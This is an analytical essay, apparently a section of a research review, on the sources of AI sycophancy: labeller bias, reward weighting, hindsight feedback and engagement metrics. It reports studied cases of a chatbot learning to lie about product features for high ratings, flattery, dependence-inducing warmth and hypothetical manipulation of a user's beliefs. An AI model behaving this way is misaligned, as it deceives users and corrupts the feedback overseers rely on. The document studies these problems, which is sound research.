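People might reward agreement with a false belief for two reasons. They may know the belief is false and still choose the more supportive answer, out of kindness or because they think the user would prefer it. Or they may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

In author-coupled labelling, people judge answers to their own prompts. The conjecture that this produces more sycophantic models rests on people's tendency to favour answers that agree with them. Suppose 20% of people share a business owner's mistaken idea of when the business breaks even. They choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent raters from the general population would then choose it 42% of the time, which gives a labeller bias of −0.32. If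 the people who wrote the mistaken prompts do the judging, they all hold the belief, so the labeller bias is +2.2 even if none of them is hurried or vain.

Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture. Independent labelling also would not remove the first reason, because people can favour a supportive answer even when they have no stake in the question, as they did with the imagined disputes in Cheng and colleagues' study.

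Researchers in neighbouring fields have compared people's own labels with those of outsiders. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts and label each one as neutral or with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27. Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Agreement between the outsiders' majority label and the author's ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than those who differed on at least two of these. Language models did better than the human outsiders on most emotions.

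Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of an AI assistant in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. Crowd workers held conversations of about ten turns with a chatbot and rated how much they liked each one. Three outsiders then rated 96 of these conversations, with instructions to judge as if they were the user. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 for conversations about an emotional experience, which is not statistically significant, and 0.35 for those about a factual topic. One user who told the chatbot about an upcoming move gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

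The outsiders also disagreed with each other a good deal, and noisy ratings can't correlate strongly with anything, so the true difference in viewpoint may be smaller than it appears from these figures.

Both studies cast doubt on whether a contract rater can reliably tell what a user felt or enjoyed. But they concern emotion and dialogue style, and neither measured whether users reward agreement with their own mistakes more than outsiders do. In the emotional conversations, users and outsiders gave almost the same average rating (3.47 and 3.50), so the users weren't simply easier to please.

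### Reducing sycophancy without knowing its source

A developer who only wants less sycophancy may not need to know where it came from. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing it. Whenever the user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

```
penalty = (1/β) × log(M_agree / M_correct)
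```

M_agree is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average among correcting ones. The penalty is zero if the result is negative, and 1 if every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. With that penalty and β = 3, a model that starts at 50% agreement stays there instead of rising to 95%. Of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

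The correction doesn't remove sycophancy already in the starting model. It also needs a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when the belief is only implied, and training may favor answers that the detector misjudges. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty. They haven't tested whether the corrected model keeps the other benefits of training.

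An earlier experiment showed that subtracting a penalty from the reward can reduce sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a reward model's internal activity to estimate how sycophantic an answer is. About 400 labelled examples were enough to train it. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of the probe's estimate from the reward.

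The researchers tested this on comments about poems. OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem with no hint of the user's opinion, after the user said they really liked it, and after the user said they really disliked it. A sycophantic model becomes more positive in the second case and more negative in the third. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores up to 32 comments and the highest-scoring one is kept. Their reward model, UltraRM, was trained on data that included both human and AI-generated preferences. The more comments there were to choose from, the more closely the selected ones followed the user's opinion, but the penalty reduced this effect.

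A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty. Papadatos and Freedman suggest one explanation is that its developers trained it only on AI-generated preferences, not human judgments. But Starling-RM is also about half the size of UltraRM and may have been too small to learn to reward sycophancy. The AI system that supplied its preferences was itself prone to sycophancy, and OpenChat-3.5 became slightly more sycophantic when Starling's developers used this reward model to train it by reinforcement learning.

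*From Constitutions to Control* instead builds the reward from an explicit rubric. If sycophancy is an item in the rubric, the developer can see how much it adds to the reward, change that amount, or prevent the fitted reward from ever counting it as a plus, even if the labels favour it. The rubric shows which trait earns the reward but not whose judgments favoured it. A penalty on agreement also works the same way whoever caused the gap, so its success doesn't show who caused it.

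### How the weights can reverse a model's direction

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single reward, while companies train on several. The extension to a mix that follows is not in their paper, but it needs only one more fact: the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. If w is the weight on users' reactions and the rest goes to contract raters, then:

```
gap of the mix = (1 − w) × rater gap + w × user gap
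```

In this invented example, raters favour correcting the plan's owner, with a reward gap of −0.4, and users favour agreeing with her, with a gap of +1.0. The last column of the table shows how often a model that initially agreed 50% of the time would agree after training at β = 1, if all agreeing answers had one score and all corrections another.

| Weight on users | Raters' part | Users' part | Gap of the mix | Agreement after training |
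|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 10% | −0.36 | +0.10 | −0.26 | 44% |
| 29% | −0.29 | +0.29 | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.16 | 54% |

Training makes the model more willing to correct people when the user weight is 10%, but more sycophantic when it is 40%. The effect reverses at a weight of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, even though neither group changes its judgments.

The increase in agreement depended on the developer, the users and the raters together. It would have disappeared if the developer had kept the users' weight at 10% instead of raising it to 40%, or if users had judged as the raters did. It would also have disappeared if the raters had been firmer, since a rater gap of −0.7 would have brought the mix to −0.02. At a fixed weight of 40%, users contributed +0.40 and raters −0.24. The developer has no separate share of the resulting +0.16 because the weights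 multiply the users' and raters' gaps, just as no share of a field's area is due to its width alone.

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update has the same form, but even knowing the weights would not be enough to check it, because reward models may score on different scales. If the users' scores in the example were doubled without any change in their preferences, the sign would change at a weight of 17%. Meta's heart model predicted a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, while Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed limits. We therefore can't work out users' share of the influence from Meta's weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts.

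### Why shares of blame stop adding up

Under strong optimisation, a model's drift can't even be divided between raters and users. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 5% of the time, and all corrections score 0. Raters add 1 point to half of the agreeing answers for being well organised, and users add 1 point to half of them for being warm. At β = 3, either group's points alone would raise agreement from 5% to 36%, an increase of about 31 percentage points. If the two effects could be added, both groups together would raise agreement by about 61 points.

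The actual rise in agreement depends on whether the two groups like the same answers. If the warm answers are also the well-organised ones, half of the agreeing answers score 2, and agreement rises by 86 points, to 91%. If the warm answers are instead the badly organised ones, every agreeing answer scores 1, and agreement rises by only 46 points, to 51%. The average score of the agreeing answers is 1 in both cases. A developer who knew only each group's reward gap could not tell these cases apart.

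Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of a model's drift. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, but the tenth is exceptionally clear and scores 2. Agreement scores 0.8 higher on average, and a model that starts at 50% agrees 62% of the time after training at β = 1. At β = 3 it agrees only 33% of the time, because training now strongly favours the few corrections that score 2. The judgments and weights are the same in both cases, and only the developer's choice of β has changed.

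### What happens when all the labels go into one pool

In these examples the developer keeps a separate reward model for each group and can at least look up each group's gap. A developer can also combine everyone's labels into one dataset and train a single reward model on it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions they had.

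A reward model trained in the usual way provably ranks answers by Borda count, a rule better known from elections. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a judge prefers it to another answer. The rule counts how many people prefer an answer but can miss how much the choice matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, and the other 20% each gain 20. The average benefit is +3.2, but answers that include the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from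 comparisons alone, however many there are. If the hidden context only adds random noise that affects every answer equally, the ranking is usually correct.

When rater and user labels are pooled, each group's weight depends on how many labels it supplies. A rater gap of −0.4 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 40% of the time, and a user gap of +1.0 means that users choose it 73% of the time. If both groups judge the same pairs, the pooled labels favour agreement once users supply about 30% of them. Users' choices can far outnumber paid ratings, so they will decide the result unless the developer limits their share, even if nobody remembers setting a weight.

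Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, to show the effect of pooling. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 52% of cases, and the harmlessness model did so in 4%. The pooled model did so in 25%, a compromise that raters had not been instructed to make.

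One remedy for mixed standards in the training labels is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. With one version of this method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two datasets combined. The method can therefore detect that a dataset mixes different standards even if nobody recorded where each label came from, but it can't identify who held which standard. A wide range of scores for an answer that praises a business plan might mean that users disagree with raters, or that raters disagree among themselves. To find out, a developer has to record the source of each label when collecting it.

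### An experiment that would separate the sources

The cleanest way to find out what each party contributes is to have different people judge the same pairs of answers. Researchers would recruit people with real questions, including many who hold a false belief that an expert can check. For each question, a model would write one answer that accepts the belief and one that corrects it, with similar length and tone, so that style doesn't distort the result as it may have done in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Four groups would then judge every pair:

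- the people who wrote the prompts
- contract raters with a tight time limit
- contract raters with plenty of time
- staff of the developer, who apply the company's own rules

The researchers would randomly assign raters to the two time limits to isolate the effect of haste. The authors should have as much time as the unhurried raters, because otherwise a difference between those two groups might come from time instead of authorship. Everyone should also say what they believe about the question before they see the answers. If raters who share the author's mistake make the same choices as the author, a preference for answers that match one's own beliefs explains the gap. If authors still favour such answers more than those raters do, a personal stake in the answer probably matters as well.

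The staff's labels would show what the company wants when its own people judge. If the reward gap for those labels is negative but the company's product has become more sycophantic, the likely causes are the other signals, their weights or the strength of optimisation.

The researchers would then train one model on each set of labels, with the same starting model, number of labels and β, and measure how often each model agrees with new false beliefs. They would need to repeat each training run, since results vary by chance, and try several values of β, because the ranking of the groups may change under strong optimisation. Further runs could mix the authors' and raters' rewards in different proportions to test whether the direction reverses, and at what weight.

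To distinguish a group that chooses agreement 45% of the time from one that chooses it 40% of the time, researchers would need only roughly 1,500 independent judgments from each, or more if the same people judge many pairs. Academics could run most of the experiment with open models, but they would need a company's help to get the staff's judgments and to replace the invented weights with real ones.

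## Would the same people judge differently if they were asked later?

Comparing different groups of judges can't show whether one person's verdict lasts. Late one evening, the owner of the business plan clicked on the answer that praised it. She might judge the same answer differently the next morning, after sleeping but learning nothing new, or six weeks later, after the bank has turned her down. Instead of asking her about that answer again, the company could also track how often she uses the assistant over the next three months.

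Proposals for longer-term feedback often treat these three changes as one. The night's sleep gives her more time to judge, the bank's letter gives her more information about outcomes, and the three months give the company a longer period to measure. If she would still choose the praise after reading the bank's letter, the short-termism is hers, but if she wouldn't, it came at least partly from when the company asked.

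### Two selves sharing one person's choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

Kleinberg and his co-authors model such a person as two selves. The impulsive self takes the next chip whenever it looks appealing. The reflective self knows how many chips it wants, but it only gets to decide when the impulsive self isn't interested. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who thinks the chips were worth it could reject that choice.

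Their model describes a feed of posts or videos, but it also works for a chatbot's replies. Each reply is worth v to the reflective self for as long as she still wants to read, and after each one she wants to continue with probability q. Doing something else would be worth W per reply. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self may keep her reading anyway, with probability p after each reply. The model then gives two averages:

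```
replies per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)
```

The first term in each line covers the replies she wanted, and the second covers those she read after she stopped wanting more. Each unwanted reply lengthens the visit and makes her worse off by W. In the following example, v is 2 and W is 1.

| What the company changes | q | p | Replies per visit | Welfare per visit |
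|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Replies stay interesting for longer | 67% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Replies end on a hook | 50% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Replies end on a stronger hook | 50% | 67% | 4 | 0 |

Better replies and hooks both raise usage from 2 to 3, but better replies raise the user's welfare by half, while hooks cut it by half. A company that only counts replies can't tell the difference. If the hook is any stronger than the one in the last row, the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app and stays away, so usage drops from 4 to 0. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that, in general, if a company can change only p, the setting that maximises usage leaves the user with no benefit.

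The company in this model wants its users to be well off, but it harms them because it assumes that people want whatever they do more of. Hiring managers who care more about users would therefore not help. Usage and welfare can still rise together, up to a point, if the replies that draw people in are also more valuable to them.

In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which gives a company some reason to trust return visits more than long ones. This fits Chai's experiment, in which the reward model that lengthened conversations most did worst at bringing people back. But the user in the table keeps returning as long as her welfare is above zero, so a retention figure wouldn't show the fall from 2 to 1. The model also assumes that she predicts her own visits correctly and that past use doesn't change what she wants. According to the paper that presents the model,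 models of addiction drop that last assumption.

### Judging after the purchase

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when judges learn the consequences of an answer before they rate it.

Their main test takes place in an imaginary shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three models or nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features, so the customer has to ask. The researchers score the result as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. If the product does meet it, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

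Letting real people make bad purchases would be slow and hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations had served it better. In the immediate version it judged straight after deciding, while in the hindsight version it was first told whether the product met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons of each kind to train small chatbots.

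When trained on immediate feedback, one of these chatbots reached a simulated satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for the purchases was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on feedback given with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41, but the purchases scored +0.18.

A judge who doesn't know the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction, so a lie that raises the customer's hopes also raises the rating. In the hindsight version, the judge learns what happened with the television from a simulation that ignores what the chatbot said. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot can't gain by lying, because lying can't change the simulated outcome. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, purchases still scored +0.12.

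People took part only after the chatbots had been trained. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants through Prolific. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, chose from a few set questions, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

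| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, customers liked both chatbots about equally. Minutes later, the same customers rated the misleading one more than a point lower. Average ratings of the other chatbot hardly moved, so being asked twice probably doesn't lower ratings by itself. The customers' first judgments were short-sighted because they lacked a single fact, and learning it was enough to change their minds.

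The study doesn't show that delayed ratings from real customers would train a chatbot equally well, because no human judgment entered the training and nobody spent their own money on a television. A shop is also an easy case, because one fact determines whether the advice was good. Judging praise for a business plan would require the simulator to predict what the bank and the customers will do.

Liang and colleagues also derive how far ahead a judge needs to see. If each week's consequences matter γ times as much as the previous week's, a judge who sees only the first N weeks can be wrong by at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the total at stake. When γ is 0.9, a judge who sees twenty weeks misses at most 11% of that total. When γ is 0.99, as it might be for a decision to leave a job, the same judge can miss up to 81%.

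The effect on flattery was small. On a test of how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight. Lower scores are better. The chatbots were trained only in the shop, where customers wanted facts rather than approval.

*Who's in Charge?* offers a rough check using real users' ratings of their conversations with Claude. The worrying conversations got more thumbs up than average. Users gave far fewer when they showed signs of having already acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. This is partly circular, because the researchers often identified such cases by the regret. But ratings stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. Consequences can only correct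 a user's judgment if the user notices them, and most of these users still held the false belief.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A developer can also reward the model at the end of a conversation instead of after each reply. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which the model receives no reward until the conversation produces an outcome, such as a solved problem. This addresses the limit of InstructGPT's training, where each reward covered one response.

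Training then has to assign credit to individual replies. One method that *UserRL* (2025) tried gives each turn the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, with more distant rewards counting less. If a four-turn conversation ends in a reward of 1 and the credit shrinks by 10% with each step back, the turns receive 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. An early question about whether the owner's budget includes rent can earn credit for a better plan at the end, even if the question annoyed her.

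*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead trains a model to estimate each turn's contribution from the final outcome. Its three tasks are maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. In all three, a developer can define and score the outcome within one conversation, which isn't true of most things people want from advice.

The obvious goal for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, is to reduce users' symptoms, an outcome that lies outside the conversation. Clinicians measure symptoms with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 for depression, but *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that the company could not do this at the scale it needed. Users find surveys a burden, and those who drop out differ from those who stay. Return visits, by contrast,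 are logged automatically.

The system therefore predicts from a finished conversation how likely the user is to return. The developers treat retention as a stand-in and combine this prediction with signals about the user's welfare, which limit how the chatbot may raise retention. Like Chai's app, the system picks each reply from several candidates, but it chooses the one with the best expected long-term value.

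*SAGE* (2026) used a shorter window on the same product. It repeatedly tested new instructions for the chatbot and kept those that brought more people back the next day. Over eight rounds, the measured gains add up to 29.4%. But the winner of any test probably won partly by luck, and after correcting for this the researchers put the gain at 13.2%. Next-day return is measured later than a click, but it is as ambiguous as the return visits that OpenAI tracks.

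### What a return visit records

At Meta, Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because users who sent more of them were more likely to be active a week later. This check is useful only to the extent that retention reflects what users later think of the assistant.

The best evidence on how judgments change over weeks comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it act more or less eager for a personal relationship. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

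After the first conversation, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who collects ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate the appeal of warmth almost threefold, though people would still prefer the warm versions after a month.

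Other measures moved the opposite way. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking something and wanting it, a pattern psychologists know from addiction research.

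Across all versions of the AI, 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking versions, one more showed this pattern than with the cold versions. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

A company would make its assistant slightly less warm if it asked these users how much they enjoyed their last conversation, but warmer if it measured their wish to return. Both measures would use four weeks of data from the same users, so collecting data for longer doesn't determine what the company learns. The study doesn't show how many users would have come back on their own, because the researchers scheduled the sessions.

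*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people stopped using AI for a time. They became less lonely than a control group, and the difference persisted two weeks after the experiment ended. By then they had gone back to AI and were not using it significantly less than the control group, so a developer who measured satisfaction by retention would have counted them as satisfied. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, and those who found the break pleasant may have been more likely to reply.

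Sustained companionship with AI characters also predicted lower wellbeing in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), apparently because people spent less time with others. The study surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. This evidence is weaker because people chose whether to use the app and almost two thirds did not answer the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for the dropouts.

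Some people return because the product helps, so a helpful product and a harmful one could have the same retention figure. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found that students with access to a mental health AI fared better on loneliness and belonging than those without. The effects were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations, but they were in the opposite direction from those in the companion data.

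### When the assistant changes the person who judges

Someone who judges an assistant again later has more experience, but if she talks to it every day, it may also have changed what she wants. Her later approval would then be partly a result of the assistant's influence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants to see more. In the paper's invented numbers, the first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, scored by his standards at the time, won't show him conspiracy theories if it plans only one step ahead. If it plans three steps ahead, it will, because −100 + 100 + 100 comes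 to +100.

The longer horizon caused the harm in this example because it left enough time for the manipulation to increase the total reward. Asking Bob only at the end is even worse. By then he approves of everything, including the first exposure, so converting him increases the reward even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this arrangement, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

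Short horizons also cause problems. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes readers' trust in the site, and only a system that optimizes over a longer horizon will account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Letting the original Bob judge everything doesn't solve the problem either. If he is already a believer when the company first asks, the system will try to keep him a believer, even if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should count, and each either permits manipulation or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful rule allows an influence only if every version of Bob would prefer it to having no assistant, so in his case the system can do nothing.

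Hindsight training has this problem too. It keeps the chatbot's claims from shaping the customer's beliefs about the television, but it assumes that her requirement is fixed. A chatbot that persuaded her she had never needed 8K would get a good rating in hindsight too. This could not happen in the study because the researchers assigned the requirements.

Bob's numbers are made up, but assistants do appear to shift people's standards. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, a flattering model left people more certain that they had been in the right, so the same people might not rate it any lower a week later. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is also its finding. The study randomly assigned American adults to flattering, challenging or neutral AI advice, or to none, and those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks.

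The two-selves model shows why that finding matters for retention. If time with other people becomes less satisfying, W falls. In the row with p at 50%, lowering W from 1 to 0.5 raises the user's apparent gain per visit from 1 to 2.5, even though the chatbot has not improved and she is worse off whenever she closes it. She would also put up with a much stronger hook before quitting, with p as high as 86% instead of 67%.

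### What each change would correct

The three ways of lengthening a judgment help different parties, and none of them helps everyone.

| Change | Contract raters | End users | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time to judge | Corrects mistakes they could have caught | Corrects impulsive clicks, but not a settled wish for praise | Leaves the weights as they were |
| More information about outcomes | Corrects mistakes that no amount of reading would reveal | Corrects false hopes, if the user notices the outcome | Supplies better labels, if the company pays for them |
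| A longer measurement window | Changes nothing about how they judge an answer | Reveals fading appeal, but also records habit | Corrects launches based on early enthusiasm, if the measure is sound |

More time would help a rater who skims. It would have helped less in Wen and colleagues' study, where evaluators used their full three minutes and could have used more, but also faced persuasive arguments for wrong answers. A pause lets users decide on reflection rather than impulse, and Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest that enforced breaks can be understood this way. None of these studies tested whether people like praise less after a night's sleep. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering advice highly after eight turns of conversation, which suggests that their liking for it is more than a reflex.

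Information about outcomes has the strongest experimental support, and it could help raters most. Raters don't know the plan's owner, so they have little reason to excuse the advice once they learn that the bank refused the loan, whereas an owner who loved the praise may blame the bank. Raters can learn of the refusal only if the developer follows up with users, which requires their consent, or simulates what happens next.

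A longer test mainly corrects the developer's judgment, since a launch test may end before the appeal of an assistant's new manner wears off. But it can also make the developer's mistake worse, because a company that would have overvalued charm in a short test may instead reward dependence while believing it has accounted for people's long-term interests. If OpenAI keeps its promise to weigh long-term satisfaction, it could ask people what they want from an assistant before the test, and ask months later whether they got it. This would guard against rewarding dependence better than counting visits, because the assistant can't influence the first answer.

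## When is chasing approval a faithful reflection, and when is it misalignment?

A company can ask people what they want from an assistant before they use it, then compare their answers with their later clicks. Sometimes the two will conflict. The owner of the business plan may say in January that she wants frank advice, then click on praise every evening in March. An assistant that praises her is following her clicks and ignoring her stated wish. Whether that makes it misaligned depends on which of the two it ought to follow, and people who call a flattering model misaligned often assume, without saying so, that it should follow the stated wish.

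### The case for reflection

Suppose a company trains an assistant on the choices of business owners, most of whom pick praise over criticism, and the assistant learns to praise. On one view, nothing has gone wrong, because the reward model was meant to learn what people choose and it did.

Shapira and colleagues come close to this view when they call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling. They contrast this with tasks where a program checks the answers, such as by running tests on code. If that check rewards wrong answers, somebody specified it badly, because it was supposed to tell right from wrong. A reward model trained on preferences is supposed to match what people prefer, so if it favours agreement, it reflects their choices.

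There is also a moral argument for following people's choices. The owner is an adult, and anyone who claims that she doesn't really want the praise has to appeal to someone else's standard, perhaps a guideline writer's or a psychologist's. Learning from behaviour also has practical advantages. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that it uses data an AI system can get and could help the system respond well in real time.

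But Shapira and colleagues' phrase describes where sycophancy comes from, and doesn't imply that anybody wanted it. They treat the lean as a bias worth correcting. A preference distribution also describes a group whose members may disagree. If 73 owners in 100 like praise and 27 want criticism, an assistant that praises all of them reflects the wishes of the 73 and imposes them on the rest. Strong optimisation exaggerates the lean further.

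### The case for misalignment

A label can also be evidence about a question the judge was trying to answer. A contract rater whose guidelines ask for the accurate answer clicks on the one he believes is accurate. If he missed the hole in the budget, his click records a mistaken belief, even though he wanted the right answer. A model that learns to write wrong answers he can't catch doesn't help him, the company that pays him or the owner.

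*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this argument about preferences in general. People construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference can serve as a proxy for a person's values but should not itself be the target. The owner's click on the praise may show that she needs confidence for a difficult meeting. An assistant that collects such clicks while she prepares to show the bank a faulty budget is misusing that evidence.

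Choosing between answers reduces judgments about accuracy, tone, length and much else to a single preference. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that this preference still captures agreement with the user but not whether an answer is better or merely more agreeable, and that collecting more comparisons cannot recover that distinction. The paper proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer they prefer.

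The paper reports no new experiments, and its claim is too strong. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored the correction higher on most prompts, so comparisons had preserved a good deal of information about the truth. Asking raters what is wrong also helps only if they can find the error, and Wu and Aji's crowd workers improved little when they had to rate accuracy separately.

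Some clicks in the training data record what a person wants, as when the owner knowingly picks encouragement, and a model that learns from them reflects that person. Other clicks are mistakes, and the model learns from them something nobody meant to teach it.

### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of alignment that he later called intent alignment. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it means an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". By this definition, an assistant can be aligned even if its results are bad. In Christiano's example, an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned with her if it bought them because it believed she liked apples.

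By this definition, an assistant that misses the hole in the budget does its job poorly but may still be aligned with the owner. It is harder to call an assistant aligned if it notices the hole but doesn't mention it because she will click to approve the praise.

It isn't obvious, though, what "trying" means for a language model. Training a model on clicks does not prove that it tries to get clicks, just as evolution selected people for having children without making that everyone's aim. Gabriel also distinguishes several meanings of "what you want", and an assistant that reads the owner's plan would need to do something different under each.

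| Standard | What the AI does | What this might mean for the owner | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Praises the plan if she typed "be encouraging" | Too literal, like the wish that King Midas made |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by it | Builds her confidence for the bank without hiding the hole | Her intentions may rest on false information or harm others |
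| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Praises the plan, because she clicks on praise | People choose things that harm them, or have learned to expect too little |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Probably mentions the hole | Somebody has to correct her actual choices, and she may still want something harmful |
| Interests | What is best for her | Mentions the hole whether or not she wants to know | Does not settle conflicts with other people's interests |

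Informed preferences, which Gabriel also calls ideal preferences, are close to the considered preferences described in earlier sections. Gabriel adds a sixth standard, values, under which the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. He prefers this standard because it can combine the others, for example by letting people direct an assistant as they like unless doing so would harm someone else.

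*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, such as clicks, are not a sufficient standard for alignment, because they may be misinformed, harmful or shaped by a person's circumstances. They are still the easiest standard to train on, which helps explain why the dispute keeps coming back.

To fully judge whether an assistant is aligned, we therefore have to specify with whom and by what standard. The same paragraph of praise can match the owner's revealed preferences, go against her interests and violate the developer's instructions.

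### Five verdicts

The table applies this to five kinds of behaviour from earlier sections.

| Behaviour | Faithful to | Misaligned with |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that a hurried rater approves | The rater's recorded choice | The rater's intention to pick the right answer, the developer's guidelines and the user's intention |
| Flattery that a user enjoys | Her revealed preference, and her instructions if she asked for it | Her interests if she relies on it, and the developer's rules if they forbid it |
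| A warmer tone that a company wants for return visits | The developer's intention and many users' revealed preferences | The considered preferences of users who come to regret the habit |
| Needless goodbyes that earn hearts | Nobody's wish, only the heart model's score | The intentions of both users and the developer |
| Encouraging harmful urges in a vulnerable minority | Those users' revealed preferences | Their interests, the developer's intention and anyone they go on to harm |

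The hurried rater's case would be easy to classify even if he had liked the wrong answer, because his judgment counts only as a stand-in for the user's and the company's. If he approves an answer because checking it would cost him his fee, his approval trains the model to reflect his working conditions, which neither the user nor the company wanted.

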